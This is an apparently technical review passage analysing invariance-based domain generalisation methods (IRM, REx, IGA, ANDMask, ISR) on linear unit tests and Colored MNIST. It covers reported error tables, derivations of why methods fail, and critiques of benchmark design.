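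For the scrambled settings, Krueger and colleagues report errors on the causes of 0.001, 0.002, 0.039 and 0.051 for IRM and 0.007, 0.002, 7.765 and 8.364 for REx, in the same order as in the table. The error on the effects is zero for every method in every scrambled setting, but scrambling cannot have fixed the methods that fail badly without it. More likely, the calculation counted every coordinate with a non-zero true weight as a cause. After a rotation, all twenty coordinates have one, so the reported error on the causes covers both causes and effects. IRM's results support this explanation: without scrambling or a confounder, its two errors under varying target noise average 0.054, close to the 0.039 it has with scrambling. If so, the scrambled results can be compared with the unscrambled ones only after averaging the two unscrambled errors, and the zeros are uninformative.

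### Changing the scale of the true weights

All these results depend on how the true weights were chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues describe them as random draws from a normal distribution, but Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, point out that the original experiments set the optimal regressor, the vector of correct weights on the causes, to all ones. Later studies copied this choice. IRMv1 also fixes its dummy multiplier at 1, and Xiao and Madhyastha wondered whether the match had helped.

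One experiment keeps the four unscrambled settings and draws the weights from causes to target, and from target to effects, from a normal distribution. A scale of 0.35 keeps the optimal regressor at roughly its original size, while a scale of 0.1 makes it much smaller. IRMv1 beats ERM in all four settings at 0.35 and loses to it in all four at 0.1. ERM trained by gradient descent still matches the performance of the exact least-squares solution, so small weights do not by themselves make the problem hard to optimise.

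Xiao and Madhyastha conclude that IRMv1 works when the optimal regressor is close to the dummy multiplier and finds worse solutions when it is not. This may be true of their runs, but it does not follow from the objective. The dummy is a single number that multiplies the finished prediction, and the representation can hold regression weights of any size. The causal rule has a penalty of zero whether its weights are 1 or 0.1. Xiao and Madhyastha also mention local minima and a poorly tuned $\lambda$ as possible reasons for the worse solutions.

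Small weights also bring the causal rule closer to IRMv1's other zero-penalty solution. If the target is $cX_1+N_Y$, predicting zero costs only $c^2v_1$ more than the causal rule does, so reducing $c$ from 1 to 0.1 divides the incentive to leave zero by a hundred. At the same time ERM may have less to lose. If the effect is $dY+N_2$, ERM's weight on it is

$$\frac{d\,v_Y}{d^2v_Y+v_2},$$

with averages over the environments in place of the variances. In the settings where the effect's noise varies, this weight falls from 0.09 at $d=1$ to 0.01 at $d=0.1$, leaving almost nothing for an invariance penalty to remove. Where the target's noise varies it hardly moves, from 0.91 to 0.88, so this second reason can account for at most half of the settings in which IRMv1 lost.

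The formula also helps interpret a result from Xiao and Madhyastha's preliminary runs with a scale of 1, in which the weights on the spurious inputs shrank towards zero on their own. When the target and effect have equal noise, ERM's weight on the effect is $d/(d^2+1)$, which is largest at $d=1$ and falls on both sides. ERM therefore relies most on the effect in a benchmark with weights of one.

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the units of measurement. If all the variables are multiplied by $k$, as when one switches from metres to centimetres, the risks grow by a factor of $k^2$ and IRMv1's squared gradient grows by a factor of $k^4$, so the same $\lambda$ acts like one that is $k^2$ times as large. V-REx has the same defect, because the variance of the risks also grows by a factor of $k^4$, while ERM's solution only changes units. A comparison that reuses $\lambda$ or $\beta$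 at a different scale therefore partly tests how well the old setting suits the new scale.

Xiao and Madhyastha report results for IRMv1 and ERM at only two scales, so their study doesn't establish the scale at which the ranking flips, and they tested neither REx nor ICP. It does show that IRMv1's lead in all eight original settings doesn't hold for linear models with causes and effects in general. Example 1 of the linear unit tests reuses this design with randomly drawn weights, but at a single scale.

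## The linear unit tests

In software engineering, a unit test checks one small piece of a program against a known answer. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to domain generalisation with six small problems that a linear predictor can solve. Example 1 is a version of the regression from causes and effects, Example 2 imitates the cows and camels problem, and Example 3 combines a weak invariant signal with a strong one that changes. Examples 1s, 2s and 3s are scrambled copies of these three. Example 2 matters most for covariate shift, because its label depends on the invariant features alone. None of the methods Aubin and colleagues tried came close to solving it.

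### Three problems and their scrambled copies

Each problem has five invariant features $x_{\rm inv}$, five spurious features $x_{\rm spu}$ and, by default, three training environments. Below, $\mathcal N_5(\mu,v)$ stands for five independent normal variables with means $\mu$ and variance $v$, and $\mathbf 1$ for a vector of five ones.

In Example 1 the invariant features are causes of the target and the spurious features are its effects:

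$$x_{\rm inv}\sim\mathcal N_5(0,\sigma_e^2),\quad \tilde y\sim\mathcal N_5(W_{yx}x_{\rm inv},\sigma_e^2),\quad x_{\rm spu}\sim\mathcal N_5(W_{xy}\tilde y,1),\quad y=\tfrac{2}{10}\mathbf 1^\top\tilde y .$$

The matrices $W_{yx}$ and $W_{xy}$ hold random normal weights. The target's noise varies because $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments, and V-REx fails when this noise varies.

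For Example 2, let $a$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. With $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ drawn from $\mathcal N_5(0,0.1)$,

$$P(a=1)=s_e,\quad P(b=a)=p_e,\quad x_{\rm inv}=0.01\,(a\mathbf 1+\varepsilon),\quad x_{\rm spu}=b\mathbf 1+\varepsilon',$$

and $y=1$ if the invariant features add up to more than zero, otherwise $y=0$. The share of cows, $s_e$, is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the background matches the animal with probability $p_e=0.95$, 0.97 and 0.99. The noise is far too small to turn a cow's sum negative, so the label practically always names the animal.

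In Example 3 the class $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and it generates both kinds of feature:

$$x_{\rm inv}\sim\mathcal N_5(0.1\,c\,\mathbf 1,\;0.1),\qquad x_{\rm spu}\sim\mathcal N_5(c\,\mu_e,\;0.1),\qquad \mu_e\sim\mathcal N_5(0,1).$$

Each environment has its own random mean $\mu_e$, which is typically about ten times as far from zero as the means of the invariant features. The invariant features are effects of the label, so the predictor that does best on the test is stable but not causal.

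The scrambled copies apply one random rotation to all ten inputs. Aubin and colleagues leave out Invariant Causal Prediction because it does not work on scrambled inputs.

| Problem | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid x_{\rm inv})$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples 1 and 1s | changes | mean fixed, spread changes | changes |
| Examples 2 and 2s | changes | fixed | fixed |
| Examples 3 and 3s | changes | fixed | changes |

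Only Example 2 and its copy are pure covariate shift. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where they call invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and *partially informative* if it does. They put Example 2 and a covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST in the first class, and Examples 1 and 3 in the second.

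### The shuffled test split and the protocol

Aubin and colleagues sample 10,000 examples per environment. They draw the training, validation and test splits from the equations above, then shuffle $x_{\rm spu}$ in the test split at random across the examples of each environment, so that a cow may receive a camel's background. The shuffled features keep their distribution but no longer carry information about the label within each environment. In Example 2 this is a further covariate shift, since the label still follows from the animal.

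Besides ERM and IRMv1, they test two methods that compare gradients. AND-mask (ANDMask) updates the model only in those directions in which the gradient of the loss has the same sign in most environments. Inter-environmental Gradient Alignment (IGA) penalises differences between the environments' gradients. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, derive it as

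$$\min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_{e}R_e\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\bar R(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{trace}\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\nabla R_e(\theta)\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk over the $m$ environments and $\alpha$ is the size of one built-in gradient step. The oracle is ERM trained on data whose spurious features are already shuffled.

For each method, Aubin and colleagues try 20 random hyperparameter settings, train each for 10,000 updates on the full data with the Adam optimiser, and keep the setting with the lowest validation error over all environments. They repeat the process, including the data sampling, 50 times. The validation data keep the spurious correlation, so in Example 3, where the spurious features predict better than the invariant ones, this selection rule favours models that use the spurious features.

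The table gives mean test errors in the three environments, in order. Example 1 has squared errors, and the others have misclassification rates.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | ANDMask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 / 14.25 / 24.22 | 0.20 / 11.98 / 21.27 | 4.47 / 18.46 / 29.48 | 0.11 / 11.39 / 20.28 | 0.05 / 11.27 / 19.93 |
| 1s | 1.61 / 14.23 / 24.14 | 0.19 / 11.92 / 21.08 | 4.55 / 18.68 / 29.81 | 0.07 / 12.13 / 21.52 | 0.05 / 11.24 / 20.06 |
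| 2 | 0.40 / 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 2s | 0.43 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 3s | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

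The oracle column suggests that the experiments did not quite follow the printed equations. In Example 1, the printed values imply that the target's own noise has variance $0.2\sigma_e^2$, which is at most 0.4. The reported oracle errors instead fit $5\times0.1^2=0.05$, $5\times1.5^2=11.25$ and $5\times2^2=20$, the values for standard deviations of 0.1, 1.5 and 2 and a target that is the plain sum of $\tilde y$. In Example 3, the best invariant predictor would have an error of 0.24 if the noise variance were 0.1, but 0.013 if the standard deviation were 0.1. The second value agrees with the oracle error of 0.01 that Koyama and Yamaguchi later obtained with the published code, so the calculations for Example 3 below treat 0.1 as the standard deviation.

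Example 1 is the only problem on which any method gets near the oracle. IRMv1 and ANDMask do so, with and without scrambling, while IGA does worse than ERM. The one-dimensional model, in which the cause and the target's noise both have variance $s$, explains why. For weights $a$ on the cause and $b$ on the effect, the two components of the gradient are

$$-2s(1-a-b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-2s(2-a-2b)+2b .$$

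They are the same for every $s$ only if $a=0$ and $b=1$. So IGA's penalty, like V-REx's, is zero only for the rule that predicts from the effect alone. Koyama and Yamaguchi left Example 1 out of their tests because $P(Y\mid x_{\rm inv})$ is not the same in every environment, but they work through a linear model in which only the strength of the effect varies. In that model, the penalty is zero at twice the causal weight, and a built-in step of $\alpha=0.5$ brings the weight back to the correct value.

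### What a background detector would score

Error rates of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 look like guessing, but they are what a model that reads only the background should get. This can be derived from the environment parameters. Grass occurs with probability

$$g_e=p_es_e+(1-p_e)(1-s_e),$$

which is 0.320, 0.500 and 0.696 in the three environments. After shuffling, the background is independent of the animal, so a model that answers "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand errs with probability

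$$g_e(1-s_e)+(1-g_e)s_e=\tfrac12-2(2p_e-1)\big(s_e-\tfrac12\big)^2 .$$

The results are 0.428, 0.500 and 0.422. IRMv1 and IGA match them to two decimals in Example 2, and all four methods do in Example 2s. ERM does slightly better in Example 2, the unscrambled version, so it must make some use of the animal there.

Before shuffling, the same background detector is wrong on only 5%, 3% and 1% of examples. The 30,000 training examples include counterexamples to it, with about 370 showing a cow on sand and 530 a camel on grass. Neither missing support nor limited capacity can explain the failure, because every combination of animal and background occurs and a linear rule on the animal classifies all of the examples correctly.

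The IRM constraint rules out the background detector in principle, because the probability of a cow given grass rises from 0.89 to 0.97 to 0.996 across the environments. But IRMv1's penalty for using the background is very small. If a model under the logistic loss adds $c$ to the log-odds of "cow" on grass and subtracts $c$ on sand, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises is $c\,(\sigma(c)-p_e)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At ERM's best value, $c=3.48$, this gradient is $-0.07$ in the environment with the strongest correlation, 0 in the middle one and $+0.07$ in the weakest. The squared gradients sum to 0.01, compared with a summed loss of 0.40. IRMv1 would need a $\lambda$ above roughly 170 before ignoring the background and giving both classes even odds ($c=0$) scored better than using the background.

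The penalty is small because the environments differ by only 0.04 in how often the background matches. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varies this gap in text classification. IRM reduces to ERM when the gap is zero. A small gap is often enough for the penalty to start working, and accuracy on shifted data tends to rise as the gap widens.

A larger penalty would be unnecessary, though, if training reached the right answer. Weights of 100 on the animal features and zero on the background give a summed loss of about 0.02 and a penalty of about 0.003. Both are lower than the background detector's, so the animal rule has a lower IRMv1 objective at every $\lambda$ and a lower ERM objective. This does not explain why neither method learns the animal rule.

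### Why training settles on the background

The animal features are 100 times smaller than the background features, so adding 1 to the log-odds takes a weight of 20 on each of the five animal coordinates but only 0.2 on each background coordinate. Plain gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, and the weight's effect on the prediction is also proportional to that size. The animal's contribution therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than the background's.

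By the time the animal begins to count, the background has already taken care of 97% of the examples. Let the animal contribute $A$ to the log-odds and the background $B$. For a given $A$, the ERM solution for $B$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1+e^{A+B}}=\frac{1-p}{1+e^{A-B}},$$

with $p=0.97$ on average. The model gets a cow on sand right only if $A$ exceeds $B$. Solving the equation at $A=B$ shows that this happens once $A$ passes about 2.1, which takes a weight of about 42 on each animal coordinate. The squared weights then add up to about 8,600, against 2.4 for the pure background detector, so any penalty on large weights makes the right answer harder to reach. Aubin and colleagues name both obstacles, gradient descent and regularisation, as the difficulty they built into the problem.

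The equation also shows that ERM keeps some weight on the background even when the animal alone is enough for accurate classification. As $A$ grows without bound, $B$ falls to a limit of $\tfrac12\ln(0.97/0.03)=1.74$. The logistic loss is never zero, so weighting the background still reduces the average loss by raising confidence on the 97% of examples where it matches the animal, although it lowers confidence on the other 3%.

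Ahuja and colleagues use a two-dimensional example, based on one by Nagarajan and colleagues, to show that the invariance constraint does not fix this problem. The label equals a binary invariant feature, and a binary spurious feature agrees with the label more than half the time. Every linear classifier whose invariant weight exceeds the absolute value of its spurious weight makes no training errors. If the loss counts errors, all these classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint, even with infinitely many environments. Ahuja and colleagues accept only the one with zero spurious weight, because they allow the spurious feature to take any value in a new environment.

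The unit test is more lenient because shuffling moves backgrounds from one animal to another but never makes them stronger than in training. A model with $A=10$ and $B=1.74$ would still pass Example 2 with practically no errors, but would fail if a later environment had backgrounds ten times as strong. A test error of zero in Example 2 therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the background, and Aubin and colleagues' claim that only predictors which ignore the shortcut will reach the minimal test error is too strong for this example.

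The oracle learns without error from animal features of the same size, so small features are not a problem by themselves. After shuffling, the background matches the animal in only 55% of the pooled examples, and a weight of about 4 on each animal coordinate is enough to outweigh it. Example 2 is difficult because the animal features, which always predict the label correctly, are learned more slowly than the background features, which nearly always do.

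Scrambling makes this competition worse for ERM. Adam adjusts its step separately for each coordinate, so it can speed up learning of the weights on small inputs when those inputs have their own coordinates. Scrambling rotates the inputs so that every coordinate contains some background, which removes this advantage. This is probably why ERM's slight lead in Example 2 disappears in Example 2s.

### Environments and spurious dimensions

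IRM fails on Example 3 for a different reason. Its objective can favour the wrong predictor, depending on the number of environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model of the same form. A label $y=\pm1$ generates invariant features with mean $y\mu_c$ and environmental features with mean $y\mu_e$, and the learner's input is a function of both. They assume unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective.

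Suppose that function is linear, with $E$ training environments and $d_e$ environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on which number is larger:

- If $E>d_e$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint, and has a classifier other than zero, ignores the environmental features.
- If $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

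When the noise is equal in every environment, the construction behind the second result uses a direction along which the class means $\mu_e$ all have the same projection. Finding it involves one equation per environment and one unknown per environmental feature, so a solution exists whenever $E\le d_e$. The best classifier along that direction is the same in every training environment, so IRM cannot distinguish this feature from an invariant one. A classifier that uses the feature then fails in a new environment with a different mean.

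Example 3 has three environments and five spurious features. Three random means in five dimensions share a projection along some direction, typically of about 1, or ten standard deviations of the noise. The invariant features together lie 2.2 standard deviations from zero. The false invariant therefore separates the classes almost perfectly, while the true one misclassifies 1.3% of examples. A perfect optimiser of IRM's objective would return the false one. Penalising differences between risks, as REx does, doesn't help either, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx.

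With six environments there are more equations than unknowns. When Aubin and colleagues vary the number of environments from two to ten, IRMv1 and ANDMask approach the oracle on Example 3 at about six. The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues has a higher threshold: for ten inputs and five invariant directions, it requires more than seven environments. When Aubin and colleagues hold the number of environments at three and add spurious features, every method gets worse on Example 3.

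ERM can keep using the spurious features up to a larger number of environments, because it needs only a boundary with every class mean on the correct side, at any distance. For random means in five dimensions, the probability that such a boundary exists is 31/32 with six environments and 1/2 with ten, by a standard counting formula.

ANDMask compares signs across environments, one coordinate at a time. With three environments, a spurious coordinate of $\mu_e$ has the same sign in all of them with probability 1/4, so at least one of the five spurious coordinates does so in about three draws out of four. This may be why ANDMask's errors on Example 3 vary so much between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.22. With ten environments, the probability for each coordinate falls to 1/512. But a rotation destroys the sign pattern, so ANDMask fails on Example 3s regardless of the number of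 environments, while IRMv1 is unaffected.

For non-linear functions of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more pessimistic result. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Almost all training examples fall in the first region, so the penalty hardly sees the rest. The bound on the share of training examples outside it is

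$$p_\epsilon=\exp\big\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big\},$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the region. A test environment whose mean lies far enough from all the training means falls almost entirely outside the region, and there the predictor is as bad as ERM. If the correlation between environmental features and label is also strongly reversed, its error can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM in this regime, since training environments that covered the whole space would be enough for ERM as well.

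The result concerns high dimensions, and its bound is weak for problems as small as the unit tests. At $\epsilon=2$ it is about $10^{-54}$ for 1,000 environmental features but 0.54 for five. The theorem also proves only that a predictor exists that satisfies the penalty but switches between two rules at the edge of the training data, not that gradient descent would find it. A network trained with IRMv1 could instead learn a simpler function that generalises to new environments. The linear result with too few environments is harder to avoid this way, because in that case the objective's best solution is itself wrong.

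### Later methods on the tests

Koyama and Yamaguchi ran their own method on Examples 2 and 3 and the scrambled copies, with five and ten environments instead of three. The table gives test errors for five environments first, then for ten.

| Problem | ERM | ANDMask | IRM | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 2s | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
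| 3 | 0.37 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.23 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.03 |
| 3s | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.02 |

They correctly describe IGA as competitive on all four problems, but its error is never more than 0.03 below ERM's. For additional environments, the unit tests draw $p_e$ between 0.9 and 1 and $s_e$ between 0.3 and 0.7. With these ranges, the formula for the background detector predicts average errors of 0.460 with five environments and 0.468 with ten. IRM's errors are 0.46 and 0.47, so even with ten environments it still appears to use only the background, on data from which ERM learns the animal. Under pure covariate shift, IRM with its penalty did far worse here than ERM, which has none.

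It is unclear why ERM does so much better than in the original experiments. Increasing the number of environments to five lowers the average match between animal and background from 0.970 to about 0.962, which reduces the animal weight ERM needs by only about 6%. The settings may also have differed. Aubin and colleagues report that more environments improve IGA drastically on Example 2 but not at all on Example 2s. Koyama and Yamaguchi find no errors on Example 2s, although both groups used the same published code.

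Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, describe Example 2 with an animal scale of 0.02 instead of 0.01, which would halve the weights needed. Their own method does without a penalty. It first finds the directions in which the environments differ, removes them, and runs ERM on what is left. The first version, ISR-Mean, works in four steps:

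1. Compute the mean of the positive examples in each environment.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these means, which finds the directions along which they vary most.
3. Keep the directions along which they vary least, as many as there are invariant features.
4. Fit a classifier by ERM to the data in those directions.

In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, ISR-Mean, like IRM, needs more environments than spurious features. Its advantage is that standard methods can reliably solve each step, while IRM's objective is non-convex. ISR-Cov compares covariances instead of means and needs only two environments, provided the noise levels of the spurious features differ between the two. Both versions require the user to know the number of invariant features.

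Wang and colleagues tested both methods with two to ten environments and 50 random seeds. On Examples 2 and 2s, both match the oracle's performance with few environments. These examples may be easier than the theory suggests, because all the label information in the background lies along one direction, the sum of its five coordinates, and removing that direction is enough. On Examples 3 and 3s, both match the oracle once there are more than five environments, while the other methods need more. Example 3 has the same noise in every environment, so it can't be used to test what ISR-Cov adds. Wang and colleagues made a variant in which the spurious noise differs between environments, and ISR-Cov matches the oracle on it with two or more environments.

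Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck to IRM to choose among the many classifiers that satisfy the invariance constraint. The bottleneck limits how much information the representation keeps. In the two-dimensional example, if the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, a score that depends on both features carries up to 1.47 bits, while a score that depends only on the invariant feature carries 1 bit. Both classify the training data perfectly, so the bottleneck favours the second.

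"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that combining invariance with an information bottleneck works whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative about the label, under assumptions about which values occur in training. It also reports that the combination is effective on the linear unit tests. For linear classification, it proves that no algorithm can guarantee success if the invariant features in new environments take values that never occurred in training. This restriction does not apply to linear regression.

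*Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) tests Examples 2 and 2s again. ERM, IRM, IGA and ANDMask still fail, with errors between 0.38 and 0.50, while the paper's proposed method has an error of 0.00 in every environment. The method trains one network by ERM and assumes that this network has learned the spurious feature. It then draws a subsample in which each of the network's two possible predictions is correct exactly half the time, and trains a second network on it. In Example 2, the subsample contains as many mismatched backgrounds as matched ones, so the background no longer predicts the label and even small weights on the animal give the right answer.

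The method needs no environment labels for training, but it works only if ERM has failed. If the first network had learned the animal, the same balancing would remove the animal's signal, so Li and Xie propose checking that network on data from a second environment. They also doubt that the method applies under covariate shift because, they say, covariate shift does not involve spurious features. Example 2 is a counterexample, since its label is a fixed function of the input and a spurious feature still accounts for nearly all of ERM's errors.

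## Colored MNIST: a colour that predicts the label until it reverses

Colored MNIST applies the cause-and-effect model of the linear benchmarks to images. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, as their second test of IRM. A network has to classify each digit as low or high. In training, a digit's colour predicts the label better than its shape does, but in the test environment the colour indicates the wrong label nine times out of ten.

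### From a digit to a coloured image

Each image goes through three steps:

1. It gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25 this label flips. The result is the final label $y$, which the network has to predict.
3. A colour code starts as a copy of $y$ and flips with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test. Code 1 turns the digit red and code 0 turns it green.

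The colour therefore matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment, while the digit group matches it 75% of the time in all three. Krueger and colleagues describe the same task with the colour names swapped, so that green goes with the high digits.

Colored MNIST is constructed so that the digit influences the label and the label influences the colour, as in the linear chain from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$. The shape is therefore a cause of the target, and the colour is an anti-causal feature. For ordinary MNIST, the causal direction between shape and label is debatable. Arjovsky and colleagues report the view that the digit a writer had in mind causes the pixels, but they argue instead that people produce the labels by looking at the pixels.

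### The label noise makes it concept shift

ERM fails on Colored MNIST because of concept shift, although researchers often cite the benchmark as a test of distribution shift in general. If we assume the two digit groups are equally common, we can use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability that a red image has label 1.

| Image | Colour matches 80% (training) | Colour matches 90% (training) | Colour matches 10% (test) |
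|---|---|---|---|
| High digit in red | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Low digit in red | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The most likely label for the same image differs between training and test. $P(X)$ also changes, because the share of images whose colour fits their digit group is 65% and 70% in the two training environments and 30% in the test. But no amount of extra training data would reveal the right label for a red digit in the test.

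The label noise in step 2 causes this, just as the blur did in the photographs of cows and camels. Without the noise, reversing the colours would be pure covariate shift.

### What colour and shape earn

| Rule | Accuracy at 80% | Accuracy at 90% | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by colour | 80 | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Answer by digit group | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A classifier that uses both the digit and the colour cannot exceed 85% accuracy in training. In both training environments, a low digit in red is more likely than not to have label 1, so the best classifier follows the colour whenever the two features conflict, and the digit affects only its confidence.

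ERM therefore favours colour. So does group DRO, because the colour rule's worst training error is 0.20 and the digit rule's is 0.25. The best test accuracy for an invariant predictor is 75%, but someone who knew that the colours had reversed could get 90% by predicting the label from the opposite colour.

### The V-REx trade-off

With the error rate as the risk, the colour rule has risks of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, and the digit rule has 0.25 in both. The colour rule's risks lie 0.05 on either side of their mean, so their variance is 0.0025. With penalty weight $\beta$, the V-REx objectives are

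$$\text{colour: }\;0.3+0.0025\,\beta,\qquad\text{digit: }\;0.5 .$$

The digit rule has the lower objective once $\beta$ exceeds 80. This threshold would be 40 if the objective used the average risk instead of the sum. The threshold also depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, a colour rule that always predicts with 85% confidence has a higher objective than the best digit rule once $\beta$ exceeds about 37. A network can also learn something between the two rules, so in practice its reliance on colour shrinks gradually as $\beta$ grows.

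Equal training risks carry over to the test because of how the environments differ. Only the rate $c$ at which colour matches the label changes, so the risk of any fixed predictor is a straight line in $c$:

$$R(c)=c\,L_{\text{match}}+(1-c)\,L_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{match}}$ is its average loss on images whose colour matches the label, and $L_{\text{mismatch}}$ is its average loss on the rest. If the risk is the same at $c=0.8$ and $c=0.9$, the line is flat, so the risk is also the same at $c=0.1$.

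MM-REx extrapolates directly along this line. The digit rule has the lower objective once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below $-0.5$. At $-0.5$, the 80% environment has weight 1.5 and the 90% environment has weight $-0.5$, which is equivalent to an environment where colour matches the label 75% of the time, as often as the digit does.

In the networks that Krueger and colleagues trained, a $\beta$ of 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training environments, so Group DRO would have selected that solution. Larger penalties raised the training risks further but made performance more even across environments, including those with reversed colours.

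Colored MNIST suits REx because the label is equally noisy in both training environments. If labels were instead flipped 20% of the time in the environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and 30% of the time in the one where it matches 90%, the digit rule's risks would be 0.2 and 0.3, and the colour rule's would be 0.2 and 0.1. The two rules' risks would have the same variance, but the digit rule's would have a higher sum, so the V-REx objective would be lower for the colour rule at every $\beta$.

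### The reported accuracies

Krueger and colleagues collect the results in one table, with accuracies in per cent. The table lists group DRO as Risk Interpolation.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images (oracle) | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
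| Best invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, so the network must have memorised some flipped labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is above 10%, so it also makes some use of shape. If it recognises every digit, its predictions follow the digit rather than the colour on about one in nine of the test images where the two conflict.

The three invariance methods' results are too close to rank, given their spreads, and none of the methods completely removes the influence of colour. A rule that uses only colour loses 75 points of accuracy between training and test. IRM loses 3.9, which is what a network would lose if colour decided about 5% of its answers. By this rough estimate, the remaining answers are right about 70% of the time, so roughly half of IRM's shortfall against the greyscale oracle would come from using colour and half from recognising the digits less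 accurately.

Arjovsky and colleagues also plot the probability of label 1 against the network's output score in each environment. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant predictor. IRM's curves are closer together than ERM's but diverge at extreme scores, perhaps because few training examples have such scores.

Some of the table's results came from tuning on the test set. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) describe how this happened in the original experiment in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. They set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues then reused the IRM settings and replaced only the penalty, so REx had the same advantage. The scores show that these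 penalties can make a network rely on the digit when test labels are used to choose the hyperparameters, but they are weak evidence of how the penalties perform without those labels.

Training starts with a weak penalty that the researcher raises later, and the timing of that increase matters a great deal. In the runs by Krueger and colleagues, raising it after about 100 passes through the data worked best. An earlier increase pushes the network towards a constant answer before it has learned anything useful. If the increase comes later, the network has already begun to memorise the training labels, so its losses approach zero in both environments and the penalties shrink with them. Given enough time, ERM alone lowers both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties on Colored MNIST while the network still relies on colour.

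Krueger and colleagues propose raising the penalty when overfitting begins, which can be detected without test data. If colour matches the label 85% of the time, no rule can exceed 85% accuracy on fresh data, so higher training accuracy indicates memorisation. However, they got the idea from looking at Colored MNIST runs and say it needs checking on another task.

A method could also succeed on this benchmark with a different kind of invariance from IRM's. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of a representation within each class, $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$, could in principle solve the task equally well. The mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in every environment, so the distribution of digits within each class is the same too. It would differ if one environment had different digits from another.

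### A two-bit version

Kamath and colleagues replace the image with two bits to find out which predictors the objectives select when training works as intended. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit group and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$. The second, $X_2$, represents the colour and differs from the label with probability $q_e$. Colored MNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, with $q_e=0.2$ and $0.1$ in the two training environments and $0.9$ in the test environment.

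Squared error makes the solutions easy to interpret. Let the predictor output $u$ when both bits are $+1$, and $v$ when the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$. Flipping both bits changes the sign of the output. If $u=v$, the predictor ignores colour. If $v$ is negative, it follows the colour when the bits conflict.

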